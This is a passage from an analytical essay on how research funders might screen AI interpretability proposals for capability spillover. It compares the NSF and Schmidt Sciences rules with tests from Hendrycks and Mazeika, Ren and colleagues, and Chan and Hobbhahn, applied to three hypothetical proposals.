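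The second measurement covers uses the researchers did not intend. A team that built a lie detector would have to try using it to raise accuracy, for instance by letting it choose among drafts. NSF's rule would not require this test, because the rule concerns where a project's safety benefit comes from.

Hendrycks and Mazeika want safety research to improve safety by more than general progress in models would have by default. Suppose that existing models score half a point higher on a safety test for each extra point of general accuracy. If a new method adds 4 points of accuracy and 5 points of safety, 2 of those safety points would be expected by default, and the other 3 are the method's contribution. A method that adds 4 points of accuracy and 2 of safety only matches the default. Hendrycks and Mazeika suggest that more cautious researchers aim for almost no effect on general capabilities,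 a standard that both methods would fail.

They also considered the objection that some long-term safety problems can only be studied in more capable models. They replied that many important problems do not need more capable models, and that safety researchers can wait for others to build those models. That answer is reasonable for a funder choosing among many proposals, but less convincing for interpretability, since some of the behaviour researchers want to explain appears only in advanced models.

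Hendrycks had fellowships from Open Philanthropy and NSF when he and Mazeika wrote the paper. Open Philanthropy could easily have known about the test, but neither of its calls for interpretability proposals required applicants to use it.

A funder would struggle to apply the test to a proposal, because there are no results to measure yet. An applicant can offer a forecast or pilot results, and the funder can ask for the measurements at the first progress report. Schmidt Sciences already pays for many projects in yearly instalments, so it could compare the two measurements before each renewal, but by then the team may have published the method.

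In 2023, Chan and Marius Hobbhahn, another AI safety researcher, wrote about when to publish research in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer the computations inside a network. They were motivated partly by concern about H3. They argued that the decision should depend on how easily a result would advance alignment compared with capabilities. They recommended showing results with high capability potential to a few trusted people first, and publishing results with low potential widely.

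Chan and Hobbhahn thought fundamental insights into how networks work carried the most risk, because they could lead to new architectures or training methods. Detection techniques such as probes seemed less risky to them, and finding one more example of a known kind of mechanism seemed very safe. They also warned that a researcher who has published five minor results without harm still has little reason to think a major one will be harmless, and that nobody can take a result back once it is published.

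They also made a strong case for openness. Alignment probably needs many people working together, and publishing helps them get feedback, build careers and find colleagues. The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda put more weight on these benefits in his reply to *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*. He thought interpretability was still reasonably far from being dangerous, and that significant barriers to sharing work would be toxic to the field. He also thought newcomers worried far too much, since a first project is unlikely to have any effect, good or bad. If he is right, a funder that mostly gives small grants to newcomers would gain little by screening every grant for spillover.

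A funder could adapt the publication test by asking applicants who would review an alarming result first, and paying for that review. This would suit independent researchers better than academics, who depend on published papers. It also doesn't settle whether to fund work that looks, from the beginning, too dangerous to publish. One researcher whom Chan and Hobbhahn consulted thought it was often better not to do such work.

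In the discussion of Wache's post, another commenter advised interpretability researchers to study a narrow target, such as a model's values, rather than do open-ended research on how models work. Anthropic's general research on Transformers had inspired capability papers, while more targeted research on steering had produced an alignment technique. The commenter also argued that most findings would end up being used to improve capabilities, because that is easier than alignment and more people work on it.

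Someone else replied that this does not follow. If developers already have many ways to make models stronger, one more may add little, while a single workable approach to alignment could help enormously. Targeted research also tends to miss problems that nobody knows about yet. Two examples are too few to settle the matter, but reviewers would find the advice easy to apply if a funder turned it into a preference for narrow projects.

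### The tests on three sample proposals

Three hypothetical proposals show how much the choice of test matters. In the first, a team trains a probe to detect deception and measures how often it catches false statements in several models. In the second, a team removes weak patterns from a model's weights to raise its accuracy, and reports the model's TruthfulQA score as the measure of safety. In the third, programmers build an open-source tool that lets anyone find and edit features inside a public model.

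The verdicts below are illustrative. They are based on the published wording of each rule or paper and were not made by the funders or researchers.

| Test | Deception probe | Weight pruning | Open-source tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSF rule | Allowed: the safety gain comes from detection | Excluded: any safety gain is a by-product of accuracy | Unclear: the tool promises no performance gain, but there is no particular system whose safety the team could define |
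| Schmidt Sciences interpretability scope | Allowed: it studies deception | Excluded, unless the team also assesses deceptive behaviour | Excluded as general-purpose auditing, unless the team adds a study of deception |
| Two measurements, from Hendrycks and Mazeika | Depends on whether choosing drafts with the probe raises accuracy | Likely to fail: accuracy rises, with no sign of extra safety | Cannot decide: the effects depend on what users do |
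| Correlation, from Ren and colleagues | Passes if detection does not simply improve with capability | Fails: TruthfulQA closely tracks capability | Cannot decide: there is no safety score to correlate |
| Publication test, from Chan and Hobbhahn | Publish widely: detection methods seem less risky | Show a trusted group first | Seek advice before release: a tool can speed up capability work, but needs users to be worth building |

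Weight pruning runs into a problem under every test, and it is the easiest case because its stated aim is higher accuracy. The team could most easily get around the Schmidt Sciences rule. Researchers commonly use TruthfulQA to study deception, so the team could argue that it had assessed deceptive behaviour. A reviewer would need to know the correlation result to see why that evidence was weak.

The probe passes most of the tests, and only the two measurements would lead the team to look for its other use. If the team ran the experiment and found that choosing drafts with the probe raised accuracy by 3 points, the funder would have to decide whether better detection justified that gain. None of the tests provides a way to compare the two, but the funder would at least know the size of the gain instead of having to guess it.

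The tool is the hardest to judge because its effects come from other people's projects, which may not exist when the funder decides. A funder could pay for the tool in stages and ask a sample of users what they did with the first version. Product teams would have little reason to answer, but published papers and public code would show some of the uses. The funder could also pay for a first version without the editing features, though someone else could add them to open-source software later.

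### The cost of a wrong decision

A strict screen stops some useful safety research, probably including many good lie detectors. Wache thought that AI could possibly be aligned without extremely good interpretability, but that this was unlikely. If Wache is right, rejecting a good project could be as serious as funding a harmful one.

A looser screen lets more of this work through, but it depends on reviewers being able to tell which projects are dangerous. Ren and colleagues found that plausible verbal arguments were a poor guide to which safety benchmarks would correlate with capability. They did not test experienced grant reviewers, and predicting a correlation is different from predicting spillover. But a reviewer who cannot tell whether an existing benchmark measures capability is unlikely to do better with a future discovery. Someone reviewing a proposal to study induction heads could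 have guessed that the results might help designers, but would have struggled to foresee a new state space model.

An example with invented numbers shows how much reviewers' skill matters. Suppose a funder receives 100 proposals, of which 95 would each do 1 unit of good and 5 would each do L units of harm through spillover. Reviewers flag 3 of the 5 harmful projects, but also 19 of the 95 good ones. Rejecting every flagged project prevents 3L units of harm and gives up 19 units of good, so it does net good only if L is greater than about 6.3.

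If the reviewers are only guessing, they still flag 19 good projects but catch just 1 harmful one, and rejecting the flagged projects does more good than harm only if L is greater than 19. But then the 5 harmful projects would do more harm than the 95 good ones could make up for, so the funder would do better to reject the whole batch. A screen based on guesswork therefore never beats the better of funding everything and funding nothing.

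No funder has published figures that would let outsiders estimate how well its reviewers predict capability gains. A funder could start by asking reviewers to record a forecast of these gains for each interpretability grant, then comparing the forecasts with measurements a year or two later. The comparison would miss rejected projects and gains that took longer to appear, and it would provide little evidence about rare breakthroughs. But before the funder began rejecting proposals based on such forecasts, it would learn whether its reviewers could predict ordinary gains, such as a few extra points of accuracy.
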